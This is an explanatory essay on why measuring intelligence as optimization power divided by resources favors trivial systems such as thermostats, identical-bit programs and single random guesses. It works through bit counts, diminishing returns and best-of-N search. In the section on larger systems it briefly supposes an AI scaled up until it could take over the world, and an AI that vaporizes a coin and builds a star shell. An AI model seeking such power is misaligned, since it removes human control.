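# Why Dividing Optimization by Resources Favors Trivially Small Systems

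## Intelligence as optimization divided by resources

Some definitions in artificial intelligence (AI) research and the philosophy of AI treat intelligence as a kind of efficiency, meaning how much a system achieves relative to the resources it uses. A well-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a series of blog posts in 2008, he suggested dividing a system's optimization power, roughly the improbability of the results it gets, by the resources it uses.

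Dividing optimization by resources tends to favor systems that stop early, because most activities yield less and less for each extra unit of effort. A system that does one easy thing with almost no resources can score higher than a large and capable one. The definition is still appealing because it penalizes slowness, and most people think less of a chess player who needs a week for every move.

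### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky set out the top half of the fraction in *Optimization* in September 2008, and at more length a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The recipe needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best by the system's own standards, and a measure over those outcomes, which for a finite list can be a simple count. Take the outcome that the system achieved. Count every outcome that ranks at least as high, including that one, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The resulting fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction gives optimization power, O, in bits:

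O = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, gives an example in which a system faces eight possible outcomes and achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, a fraction of 1/4, so the system has exerted 2 bits of optimization. The best outcome would have counted as 3 bits, the fourth best as 1 bit and the worst as 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the fraction, so 20 bits means achieving an outcome in about the top millionth.

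Counting works when there are finitely many outcomes and all are equally likely. Otherwise, the review replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Two bits then means that this chance was one in four.

The scale uses only the rank of outcomes. With eight equally likely outcomes, the second-best scores 2 bits whether it is nearly perfect or barely better than the third. The scale also has a maximum when the outcome space is finite, which is 3 bits in this example, but there is no limit on the resources a system can use.

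Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate O exactly for real problems. He used a Toyota Corolla as an example of an optimized object. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms would make a vehicle as good, and counting them would be impractical. He offered the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

O does not depend on how the system reached its outcome. A program that inspects all eight possibilities and keeps the best scores 3 bits, and so does a program that works out the best one directly. One reader of *Optimization* remarked that if the measure ignores the number of evaluations, the time and the resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries everything. This is a good reason to divide O by the resources used.

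### Why divide by resources

In the same post, Yudkowsky recalled a senior AI researcher who proposed to quantify a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as lines produced when they should count them as lines spent. Yudkowsky thought memory and processing power should also be counted as spent, so he suggested measuring optimization power and dividing it by the resources used. If O is the optimization power and R is the resources used, whether operations, samples, energy or time, the ratio score is O divided by R.

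(He also floated an alternative: measure how much prior cognitive optimization it takes to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. The division is the part that caught on.)

Yudkowsky had natural selection in mind. Selection built the butterfly, which human engineers still cannot do, so it looks formidable if you consider only optimization power. But it works very slowly. His 2007 post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* goes through the standard formulas. A gene that gives its bearers a fitness advantage s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of size N. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, and the mutation has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population at all. A human programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

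*Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, which Yudkowsky posted in October 2008, puts the total resources used by natural selection at 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. He argued that human engineers with the same resources would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology. A measure of intelligence should therefore give natural selection a lower score than the engineers.

A hypothetical example shows how heavily dividing by resources penalizes selection. Suppose that selection has accumulated a billion bits of optimization over its 10⁴⁴ trials, and that a team of engineers has achieved a thousand bits in a thousand trials. Selection leads by a factor of a million on O alone, but its ratio score is 10⁻³⁵ bits per trial, compared with 1 for the engineers. Selection would still score lower with any total below 10⁴⁴ bits.

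Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reached the same formula by a different route in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (June 2013). He started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which the two AI researchers had distilled from many earlier definitions. Muehlhauser called this ability "optimization power", a looser use of the phrase than the count of bits. He then imagined two agents with roughly equal ability to shape the world to their preferences, one of which needs far more resources to do it. The agent that needs fewer resources seems to be optimizing more intelligently, so he adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as MIRI's working definition, while acknowledging that it was imprecise.

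Muehlhauser's example supports penalizing resource use, but it gives much less support for dividing by resources. If two agents achieve the same result and one uses fewer resources, O/R ranks that agent higher, but so does any score that falls as resource use rises, such as O/R² or O minus R. In his footnote toward a more precise definition, Muehlhauser himself asks only for "a penalty for resource use", which can take many forms.

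### Where the ratio agrees with plain dominance

One system dominates another if it achieves at least as much, uses no more resources, and does strictly better on at least one of these two measures. We can tell without a formula that the dominant system used its resources better. The invented systems below, with operations as the resource, show where the ratio score adds something to that judgment.

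| Comparison | System | O (bits) | R (operations) | O/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal output | A | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| | B | 20 | 400 | 0.05 |
| Equal budget | C | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| | D | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| More output for more spending | E | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| | F | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |

A dominates B and C dominates D, and in both pairs the ratio is higher for the dominant system. It would also be higher for a system that achieved more than another while using fewer resources, since a larger numerator and a smaller denominator both raise the ratio.

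The trouble starts with E and F. F achieves more optimization but uses more resources, so neither dominates. The ratio still scores E more than three times as high, entirely because the formula requires a system that uses ten times the resources to achieve ten times as many bits to keep up. It is unclear why bits should have to grow in proportion to resources. E's ten bits correspond to a target of about one in a thousand, and F's thirty bits to a target of about one in a billion. F scores lower even though it hit a target roughly a million times smaller with ten times the resources.

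The same thing can happen to a single system as it keeps working. Suppose a program has reached 8 bits after 10 operations, 12 bits after 20 and 14 bits after 40. Its results keep improving, but its ratio score, which is its average return on resources, falls from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.35 bits per operation. Its marginal return, the extra optimization from one more unit of resource, falls faster: 0.8 bits per operation over the first ten, 0.4 over the next ten and 0.1 over the last twenty. Economists call this diminishing returns. If returns diminish from the first unit on, and a system that uses no resources achieves nothing, the average falls with every unit used. The program therefore gets its best score by stopping at the first opportunity.

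A reader made this point with money in the comments on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, a book chapter he wrote with Anna Salamon. The reader observed that giving someone so much money that they get little marginal value from it does not make them stupider. Another reader replied that the definition counts only the resources a task needs, so someone who can solve a problem for $5 can still solve it for $5 after receiving a million. The first reader accepted this. The reply does resolve the problem for unused money, but not for the program above, which used all forty operations and gained something from each.

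### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky never strongly defended dividing optimization by resources. When the economist Robin Hanson objected that it made little sense and that a production function would serve better, Yudkowsky agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it was "a very naive method". He wrote that he had wanted some measure of efficiency and that this was not a very good one, partly because two minds can have identical ratios and still differ greatly in how well designed they are.

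He also had doubts about the denominator. Division suits resources that come in interchangeable units, such as processor cycles, but it suits ideas badly. If a writer draws on a thousand unique memories to produce one unique essay, it is unclear how much resource the essay took. Even interchangeable resources need an exchange rate before anyone can add different kinds together. If one program runs for 10 seconds in 1 gigabyte of memory and another runs for 5 seconds in 4 gigabytes, which one used less depends on how many seconds a gigabyte counts for.

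Economists would value resources at their market price. Yudkowsky answered that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", and that a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. An outside observer also can't take market prices for granted when judging how smart the whole economy is.

He considered taking the prices from inside the system instead. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a well-run AI balances its resources until it expects no gain from shifting a unit from one task to another. An AI in that state has consistent internal prices. But an observer can't use those prices to measure the AI's competence, because interpreting them requires assuming that the AI is well run. If an AI values one unit of memory as highly as two units of processor time, memory may really be worth twice as much, or the AI may be half as good at using its processor.

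Yudkowsky kept a much more modest claim, that one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. He wrote that he might have to be content with "a partial ordering among intelligences", which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. He admitted that the phrase about dividing by total resources was more a reminder to pay attention to resources than something one could calculate.

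In the table, this ordering ranks C above D, but it cannot rank E and F until someone learns what E would achieve with F's hundred operations. Yudkowsky's argument about natural selection supplies this kind of missing information by imagining the engineers with selection's budget. That is plausible for engineers and selection, where the difference is enormous, but harder elsewhere. One reader objected that an observer who has seen two minds at different budgets has no data on what either would do with the other's, and wondered whether a human with ten times the memory would work better or merely feel overwhelmed. One system might also do better on small budgets and the other on large ones, and then even full information would leave the pair unranked.

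Yudkowsky's later work focused more on curves than on single ratios. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on whether AI systems that improve AI could set off runaway growth in intelligence, he proposed formalizing return-on-investment curves as the next step. Muehlhauser still adopted the ratio of optimization to resources for MIRI that year, nearly five years after Yudkowsky had called it naive.

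### Two failures to avoid

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* contains two requirements for a single intelligence score that are hard to satisfy together. First, natural selection should not score as high as human engineers. Second, nothing should score very high if it couldn't build a wooden wagon, even if it wanted to and had hands. The second requirement comes from Yudkowsky's list of criteria for a good definition.

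The ratio score meets the first demand easily but has trouble with the second. In the comments on Muehlhauser's draft, a reader warned that if "resources" means all resources, bacteria might be smarter than humans, because they accomplish far less but also use far less. The reader added that, on the same reading, an AI could not become more intelligent by adding hardware.

The reader suggested separating internal resources, such as a larger brain, from external ones, such as a larger bank account. Intelligence would then be an agent's optimization power with its set of available actions held fixed. This solves the problem with bacteria, since a human's brain no longer lowers the human's score, but it also ignores all other resources used inside the agent. A machine that picks the best action by checking every possibility internally would again get the highest score.

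The two demands are hard to reconcile because, in both of the comparisons behind them, the side that achieves more can also be the side that uses more resources. Natural selection has achieved a great deal with an astronomical amount of resources, and the engineers are supposed to rank above it because they used far less. A human achieves a great deal and uses a great deal, yet is supposed to rank above a bacterium, which achieves little and uses almost nothing. Dividing by resources can put the engineers above natural selection, but it can also put the bacterium above the human. Ignoring resources ranks the human above the bacterium but can also rank natural selection above the engineers.

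So a score can fail by ranking trivial systems highest, which achieve little, or only one easy thing, using very few resources. It can also fail by favoring brute force, which gets better outcomes only by trying more candidates, with no better way of choosing them. The question is whether any formula that uses only O and R can avoid both failures.

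## Thermostats, ants and a ten-million-bit program

A household thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches a furnace on or off, is about as trivial as a working system gets. Suppose it makes one comparison a minute and keeps the room within a half-degree band, in a house where the temperature could otherwise be anywhere in a 50-degree range. If all temperatures in that range are equally likely without the thermostat, the chance of the room being in the band is one in a hundred. The thermostat therefore achieves log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. It makes 60 comparisons an hour, so its ratio score for the hour is 0.11 bits per operation.

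Suppose a person achieves 1,000 bits in an hour of work. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but if it is 10¹⁵ a second, the hour uses 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and the person scores 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits per operation. The thermostat's score is about 400 trillion times higher.

To match the thermostat's score, the person would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ bits in the hour. Because the number of possible outcomes limits O, that would require about 50 million gigabytes of output, with every bit correct. Even if the person achieved a million bits instead of a thousand, and the brain performed a thousandth as many operations, the thermostat would still score about 400 million times higher.

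The 6.6-bit figure is rough, though its uncertainty matters little next to a factor of 400 trillion. On a mild day, the unheated room might have a one-in-four chance of being in the band anyway, which would reduce the thermostat's score to 2 bits. The calculation also treats the hour as a single outcome. If the sixty readings were independent, their bits would add up to about 400, or 6.6 per comparison. But a room can't cool much in a minute, so the readings are far from independent, and the right total is somewhere between 6.6 and 400 bits.

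*Measuring Optimization Power* contains a test for when it is useful to say that a system optimizes. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to say that it wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" covers the facts. Talk of optimization becomes useful when an observer can disturb a system and can't predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. When someone opens a window, most householders can't say when the thermostat will switch on the furnace, but they know roughly what temperature the room will return to. An engineer with a good model of the house could predict the switching as well. Yudkowsky accepts that the test depends on what the observer knows, so it gives no general reason to deny that thermostats optimize.

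The score is also sensible if the only goal is to control the temperature. A person sitting by the furnace with a thermometer and a switch would achieve the same 6.6 bits with far more operations, so the thermostat scores higher. The odd result comes from comparing systems with different goals, because the goal limits how many bits are available. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It can achieve only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

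### What to charge for

So far we have counted only operations as a resource, which strongly favors the thermostat because it leaves out the furnace's work. Suppose we count energy instead. Over the hour, a furnace drawing 10 kilowatts uses 36 million joules, and thermostat electronics drawing a thousandth of a watt use 3.6 joules. A brain running at about 20 watts uses 72,000 joules.

| Resource charged for the hour | Thermostat's score | Person's score | Higher score |
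|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.11 bits per operation | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits per operation | Thermostat, by 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Energy of the electronics and the brain | 1.8 bits per joule | 0.014 bits per joule | Thermostat, by about 130 |
| The same, plus the furnace for the thermostat | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ bits per joule | 0.014 bits per joule | Person, by about 75,000 |
| Time | 6.6 bits per hour | 1,000 bits per hour | Person, by about 150 |

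The two systems do exactly the same things in every row. Only the accounting changes, and it is enough to reverse the ranking.

The comparison may seem unfair because it counts the furnace's energy for the thermostat but only the brain's energy for the person, who might be working in the same heated room. If the furnace counts for both, each uses about 36 million joules, and the person's score is about 150 times the thermostat's, which is the ratio of their bits. Dividing by energy then hardly affects the comparison, because the furnace accounts for nearly all the energy in both cases.

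A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested counting something as a resource in the denominator only if it could serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. In economic terms, it must have an opportunity cost. The thermostat's comparisons have none, because its circuit has no other use. The gas is a resource because it could have heated water instead, and so is an hour of the person's attention. The original calculation counted the comparisons and left out the gas, when by this test it should have done the opposite.

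The reader also concluded that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. An agent that uses all its resources on what it ultimately wants gives up nothing else that it wants. O ranks outcomes by the system's own standards, and by the thermostat's standards, if it has any, only a warm room matters and the gas has no competing use. Only the householder has other uses for the gas. The ratio score therefore uses the thermostat's goal for the numerator and the householder's for the denominator.

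Memory creates a similar problem. In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's definition, one reader brought up a giant lookup table that stores an answer for every situation an agent could face. It would perform as well as the agent it copied, but the reader hesitated to call it intelligent because it uses so many resources. The table does use an enormous amount of memory, but it scores very well if the resource is operations, since it only has to look up each answer. Another reader replied that such a table could never exist, because a single frame from a video camera would require something like 256^1,000,000 entries and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ particles. But small tables do exist, and an observer who counts only operations will rate them above any program that has to work out the same answers.

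People can at least measure energy in both brains and machines. *Can machines think efficiently?* proposes extending the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to include the energy spent on answering the questions. A thermostat's low energy use wouldn't help it pass, because it would still have to hold a conversation. The proposal is also meant to make society weigh the time that AI saves against its "total resource cost". This raises the furnace problem again, because someone has to decide whether the total includes only the electricity for the answers or also a share of the energy used to train the model and cool the building.

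### Larger systems with lower scores

Readers of Yudkowsky's definition noticed that it could penalize growth. In a December 2011 forum thread, one reader imagined an AI whose owner doubles its optimization power by tripling its resources. The improved AI is less intelligent by the ratio score. The reader then imagined repeating the process until the AI could take over the world, at which point it would score extremely low. After ten rounds, the AI has 1,024 times its original optimization power and 59,049 times its original resources, so its score is 1.7% of the original.

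Another reader replied that no sensible agent should get such a poor return, because with three times the resources it could at least do three times as much of what it was already doing. This works for three separate jobs, because bits add up across independent outcomes. Three thermostats in three houses achieve about 20 bits with 180 comparisons an hour, so their joint score is still 0.11. But it doesn't work for a single job. Three copies of a chess program that examine the same position will choose the same move, so the extra computers achieve nothing. Someone in the thread pointed out that AI algorithms typically gain less than proportionally from extra resources, and that mathematical results often rule out anything better. If so, a runaway improvement in AI would count as an "intelligence implosion". Another reply observed that this should reassure nobody, because the systems would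 still be gaining optimization power.

A reader in the same discussion asked whether a mouse is more intelligent than an ant. The mouse clearly has more optimization power, but it also has a much larger brain, so the ant might score higher once you divide by brain size. Commonly quoted estimates are about 250,000 neurons for an ant and 70 million for a mouse, so the mouse needs 280 times as many bits to tie. If the ant achieves 20 bits by finding food and bringing it home, the mouse has to achieve 5,600. It might manage this over many separate tasks, but nobody has measured O for either animal. If the resource is body weight, the mouse needs several thousand times as many bits, since it weighs about 20 grams and a typical ant only a few milligrams. The reader objected that a definition of intelligence shouldn't leave the answer in doubt, but did not claim that the ant would win.

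Another reader imagined one AI system that runs on a supercomputer and thinks at a third-grade level, and another that runs on a phone and thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer's system more intelligent despite its inefficiency, but the phone's system gets a far higher ratio score. If second-grade performance is worth 50 bits, third-grade performance is worth 60, and the phone uses one unit of computation, then the phone scores 50 and the supercomputer, which uses 1,000 units, scores 0.06. The supercomputer would need 50,000 bits to tie.

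The phone's score is of some use. A system that reaches second-grade level on a phone is probably well designed, and an engineer would be eager to try it on the supercomputer, though the score doesn't show whether it would improve there. The reader concluded that "intelligence" in ordinary English refers to power, not efficiency. That seems right about the word, although natural selection would still score very high by that measure.

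### Ten million identical bits

In all these cases the system with the higher score has less optimization power. But a reader named Toby found a trivial program with enormous optimization power. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he described two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In one, all the bits must be the same, and in the other, they must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song.

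Only two strings satisfy the rule about consecutive bits: all ones and all zeros. (Yudkowsky's reply calls this the "alternating-bits problem", but a rule that every bit must differ from the one before would also have exactly two solutions.) Two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings are good enough, so a program of a few lines that outputs either one achieves 9,999,999 bits of optimization.

Many more strings make a nice song, so the song is worth fewer bits. If a million of the ten million bits could take any value without spoiling the song, it would be worth about 9 million bits. Yet writing a song is harder, and Toby thought a system that did it would show more intelligence.

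Dividing by resources makes this worse. If the short program writes one bit per operation, it scores about 1 bit per operation, nine times as high as the thermostat. A system that composes the song in 10¹⁵ operations scores 9 × 10⁻⁹. But the short program scores higher even before the division, so the division is only part of the problem. Its programmer can also raise O to 99,999,999 bits by changing one number in the code from ten million to a hundred million.

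Toby also asked about a hard problem with equally few solutions, such as finding the shortest route through many cities (the travelling salesman problem). If only two strings of the same length encode an acceptable route, O is again 9,999,999 bits, because O depends on the number of solutions and not on how hard they are to find.

### Moving the difficulty up a level

Yudkowsky did not dispute the count. He answered that the identical-bits task looks easy because people see the solution at once and invent a short program for it without noticing any effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might have to struggle over every bit, yet might find it very easy to sing MP3s. If someone had to guess strings at random and a sealed box reported only success or failure, the identical-bits task would be harder, since fewer strings pass.

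A reader objected that the sealed box changes the problem. If the box instead graded each attempt and the system could learn from the grades, the identical bits would again be much easier than the song. Suppose the box reports how many bits from the start of the string match the first one. The system can correct the first bit that doesn't match, resubmit the string and repeat, finishing after at most 9,999,999 corrections. Blind guessing would take around 2^9,999,999 attempts on average. Yudkowsky is right that rarity under random selection is a well-defined quantity, but the objection shows that it is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a system that can use feedback.

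He proposed looking for the difficulty one level up, in how hard it is to find a program that solves the problem. The identical-bits task is trivial at that level, because a program for it appears very early in any sensible ordering of possible programs. Suppose the shortest such program is 800 bits long, about a hundred characters. Tossing a coin to choose each of 800 bits would produce a working program with a probability of at least one in 2⁸⁰⁰, so finding one takes at most 800 bits of optimization. If the shortest program that produces a nice song is a million bits long, finding it could take up to a million bits. The song now scores far higher than the identical bits, as Toby thought it should.

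The measurement is harder at this level because program lengths depend on the programming language, and there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that there is "no absolute easiness" apart from random selection, which he takes as the base case.

It is also unclear who should get the credit for a program's results. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, only had to optimize once, while the machine had to optimize every game separately. He observes that people who see an obvious program that produces many solutions are no more impressed by all the solutions together than by the writing of the program. This explains why nobody admires ten million identical bits. But this standard measures the achievement of whoever found the program,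 when the original aim was to score the program itself. Applying it consistently would give Deep Blue's programmers the credit for its victories. It would also give natural selection, which is supposed to rank below human engineers, much of the credit for the engineers' designs.

*Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* reproduces a wiki summary of Yudkowsky's definition that suggests dividing by "the amount of prior optimization that had to be done on the system" as an alternative to dividing by resources. This helps the trivial program even more. With 9,999,999 bits of output and at most 800 bits of prior optimization, it scores at least about 12,500. A song-writing program that took a million bits of prior optimization and produces a song worth 9 million bits scores 9. Replacing R with a measure of how hard a program was to find therefore makes the ranking worse, although replacing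 O with the same measure corrects it.

### Crossing domains

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", and the cross-domain requirement is another reply to the objection. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The thermostat and the identical-bits program are even narrower than the bee. In his answer to Toby, Yudkowsky added that it is more natural to speak of optimization when a system performs well on several problems. With only one problem, a description of the system's goal may be hardly any shorter than a description of its output, so the goal explains very little.

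Toby pressed him on which domains to include. They can't all be included, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. Someone has to choose a set of problems, and the choice matters a lot. For example, if every length of string counts as a separate task, a program that takes the length as an input and prints that many ones succeeds at an unlimited number of tasks.

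Even a sensible list of domains does not help much if the measure accounts for breadth only by averaging across them. If a thermostat achieves 6.6 bits on one task in a hundred and nothing on the others, averaging divides its score by a hundred, which reduces its lead from a factor of 400 trillion to a factor of 4 trillion.

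## Random search and the arithmetic of diminishing returns

The figures for thermostats, people and AI systems depend on guesses about how many bits each achieves and how many operations each uses. Random search doesn't require such guesses, because a short formula gives its expected optimization power. A random searcher draws N candidates, each equally likely to be any of the possible outcomes, and keeps the best one. The resource is N, the number of draws.

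### The best of N random draws

A single random draw from a very large set of outcomes has a one-in-two chance of landing in the top half, which is worth at least 1 bit. It has a one-in-four chance of scoring at least 2 bits, and in general a 2⁻ᵏ chance of scoring at least k bits. Integrating 2⁻ᵏ from zero to infinity gives the average score, which is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

The median random draw falls in the middle of the ranking and scores 1 bit, but the average is higher because a few draws score much more. One draw in 1,024, for example, scores 10 bits or more.

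Suppose the searcher has made N draws and makes one more. Each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the new one has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being better than all the earlier ones. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves an equivalent result for language models. If a model generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, that answer has a higher rating than a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1).

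If the new draw wins, it is equally likely to be any of the outcomes better than the old best. It is therefore a random draw from a smaller set, and it improves the result by another 1.44 bits on average. Multiplying the improvement by the chance of winning gives 1.44/(N + 1) bits for the extra draw. The second draw adds 1.44/2 bits, the third adds 1.44/3, and so on, so the expected total is

O = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ÷ ln 2 = H_N ÷ ln 2

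where H_N, the N-th harmonic number, is the sum in brackets.

| Draws (N) | Expected O (bits) | Bits added by the last draw | O/N | (O − 1.44)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 0.0094 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 0.0000014 | 0.000021 | 0.000019 |

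For large N, the expected total is close to log₂ N + 0.83, so doubling the number of draws adds about one bit.

The forum post *How to measure optimisation power* quotes a wiki that gives a slightly different figure, log₂ 1,000,000 or 19.9 bits, for a solution that would take a million random tries to match. The post asks what "a million random tries" means, and there are two reasonable answers. Finding an outcome in the top millionth takes a million draws on average, and the worst such outcome is worth 19.9 bits. A search of exactly a million draws has only a 63% chance of finding one, but it sometimes finds something much better, so its best result averages 20.8 bits.

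The formula applies to easy and hard problems alike, because random draws ignore how the outcomes relate to each other. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compared a system that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. The second system seems more powerful, even if a random search is equally likely to find either summit.

### A single guess gets the highest score

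The ratio score in the table is highest for one draw, at 1.44 bits, and falls with every draw after that. The million-draw search gets about 14 times as many bits as a single draw but scores about 70,000 times lower. The division was meant to penalize brute force, and it does so heavily, but it also gives the top score to one blind guess, which involves no search. If a draw counts as one trial, the guess also outscores the imaginary engineers who achieved a thousand bits in a thousand trials, or 1 bit per trial.

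Better search outscores a single random guess only when the budget is small. A searcher that gets three times as many bits as random search at every budget scores 1.47 bits per draw with eight draws, just ahead of the single random guess. With nine draws it scores 1.36 and falls behind, even though its total has risen to more than 12 bits.

One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* complained that an exhaustive search would get different scores after ten minutes and ten years, so the measure isn't well defined until someone specifies the resources. Another replied that the score belongs to a complete system, including its code, hardware and available power, rather than to an abstract algorithm. For random search, dividing by resources makes the score depend far more on the budget. O varies by a factor of 14 between one draw and a million, while the ratio score varies by a factor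 of 70,000.

### Subtracting the first draw

A natural fix is to give no credit for what a single random draw achieves, so the last column of the table subtracts 1.44 bits from O before dividing. One draw now scores zero, but the highest score comes at only three draws. A fourth draw lowers the score, and a million draws score about 20,000 times lower than three.

Research on language models offers another way to start the scale at zero. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares the best of n answers with a single answer using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The derivation uses the fact that the score of a random draw follows an exponential distribution, then applies a 1953 result by Alfréd Rényi about the largest of n such quantities, which also leads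 to the harmonic numbers above. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

With n = 1 the divergence is zero, because selecting from a single draw changes nothing. With a million draws it is about 18.5 bits. Divergence per draw is highest with five draws, at 0.23 bits. The highest-scoring number of draws therefore depends slightly on the correction for luck, but three and five random draws are both trivial searches.

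These formulas assume that there are far more possible outcomes than draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the KL formula with exact values for sets of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand equally likely outcomes. The two agree closely while n is small relative to the number of outcomes, but the exact value levels off as n grows. O levels off too. With eight outcomes it can't exceed 3 bits, yet H_N/ln 2 gives 3.3 bits for five draws. Large searches of small sets therefore score even lower than the table suggests, which increases the advantage of stopping early.

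### Why the average never rises

Random search is one case of a general result. Let f(R) be the optimization that a system achieves with resources R. Suppose that f(0) is at least zero and that f is concave, so each additional unit of resources adds no more optimization than the one before. Then f(R)/R never rises as R increases.

To prove it, take a smaller budget a and a larger budget b. The smaller budget lies a fraction a/b of the way from zero to b. On the straight line from the graph's starting point to its value at b, the height at a is

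(a/b) × f(b) + (1 − a/b) × f(0)

Because f is concave, f(a) is at least this high. The second term is at least zero, so dropping it can only lower the total, which leaves

f(a) ≥ (a/b) × f(b)

Dividing both sides by a gives f(a)/a ≥ f(b)/b. The smaller budget has at least as high a ratio score as the larger one.

The two scores are equal only if f is a straight line from the origin up to b, so that each unit of resource adds the same number of bits. If returns diminish at all from the first unit onward, the smallest possible budget has the highest score. This is true however good the system is, because doubling f at every budget doubles every score and doesn't change which budget scores highest.

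When a search keeps the best of N independent draws, this holds for any measure of quality whose lowest possible score is zero. An extra draw improves the result only if it beats every earlier draw, which becomes less likely as the search continues. Measuring quality in bits affects how quickly the returns diminish, but they diminish on any scale.

### When a larger budget scores higher

The proof fails if the curve bends upward somewhere. Returns can increase when early work makes later work easier. In a crossword, for instance, each answer supplies letters for others, so a solver may fill the second half of the grid faster than the first.

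Start-up costs also break the pattern. Suppose a program uses 100 operations to load its data and then achieves 1 bit per operation. After 101 operations it has 1 bit and a score of about 0.01. After 200 it scores 0.5, and after 1,000 it scores 0.9. The average keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it, and the program has no reason to stop early. (One proposed remedy for the ratio score deliberately adds a fixed cost like this to every system.)

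Subtracting the bits from the first random draw has a similar effect. The first draw then adds nothing and the second adds 0.72 bits, so returns increase at first. They diminish after that, so the number of draws with the best score rises only from one to three.

Many real tasks probably follow an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then little left to gain. Here is an invented example:

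| Operations | Total bits | Bits per operation over the last ten | Average bits per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 21 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

The marginal return peaks at 30 operations, but the average keeps rising until 40 because the marginal return is still above it. Between 30 and 40 operations, the system gains 0.6 bits per operation, which raises the average from 0.40 to 0.45. Over the next ten it gains only 0.3 bits per operation, so the average falls. On a smooth curve whose average has a single peak, that peak comes where the marginal return has fallen to equal the average return.

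The same rule explains why the average peaks at three draws. When the first draw's bits are subtracted from the total, two draws average 0.36 bits each. The third draw adds 0.48 bits, which raises the average to 0.40. The fourth adds only 0.36, which lowers it.

With an S-shaped curve, the ratio score therefore doesn't favor the very smallest budget. In this example, it still favors stopping at 40 operations, although another 20 would add 4 bits. The S-shape also doesn't prevent other systems from scoring higher. A single random guess scores 1.44 bits per draw, more than three times this system's best score if a draw takes one operation.

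### Running three copies

The forum reader who thought that any sensible agent should at least triple its optimization power with triple the resources was in effect denying that returns diminish. If an agent can always run three copies of itself, then f(3R) is at least 3 × f(R). But if f is concave and f(0) is at least zero, then f(3R) is at most 3 × f(R). Both can be true only if f(3R) equals 3 × f(R) and the average stays constant.

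That is what happens on separate problems, as with the three thermostats. Three random searchers that each make a thousand draws on a different problem achieve 32.4 bits in total. Dividing by resources is sensible here, because it gives them the same score per draw as one searcher. Another reader of Yudkowsky's definition imagined a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states. The machine achieves 3 bits the first time and 6 bits in total after solving the puzzle again, and the reader found it strange to call it stronger just for having run twice. Dividing by the number of runs gives 3 bits in both cases.

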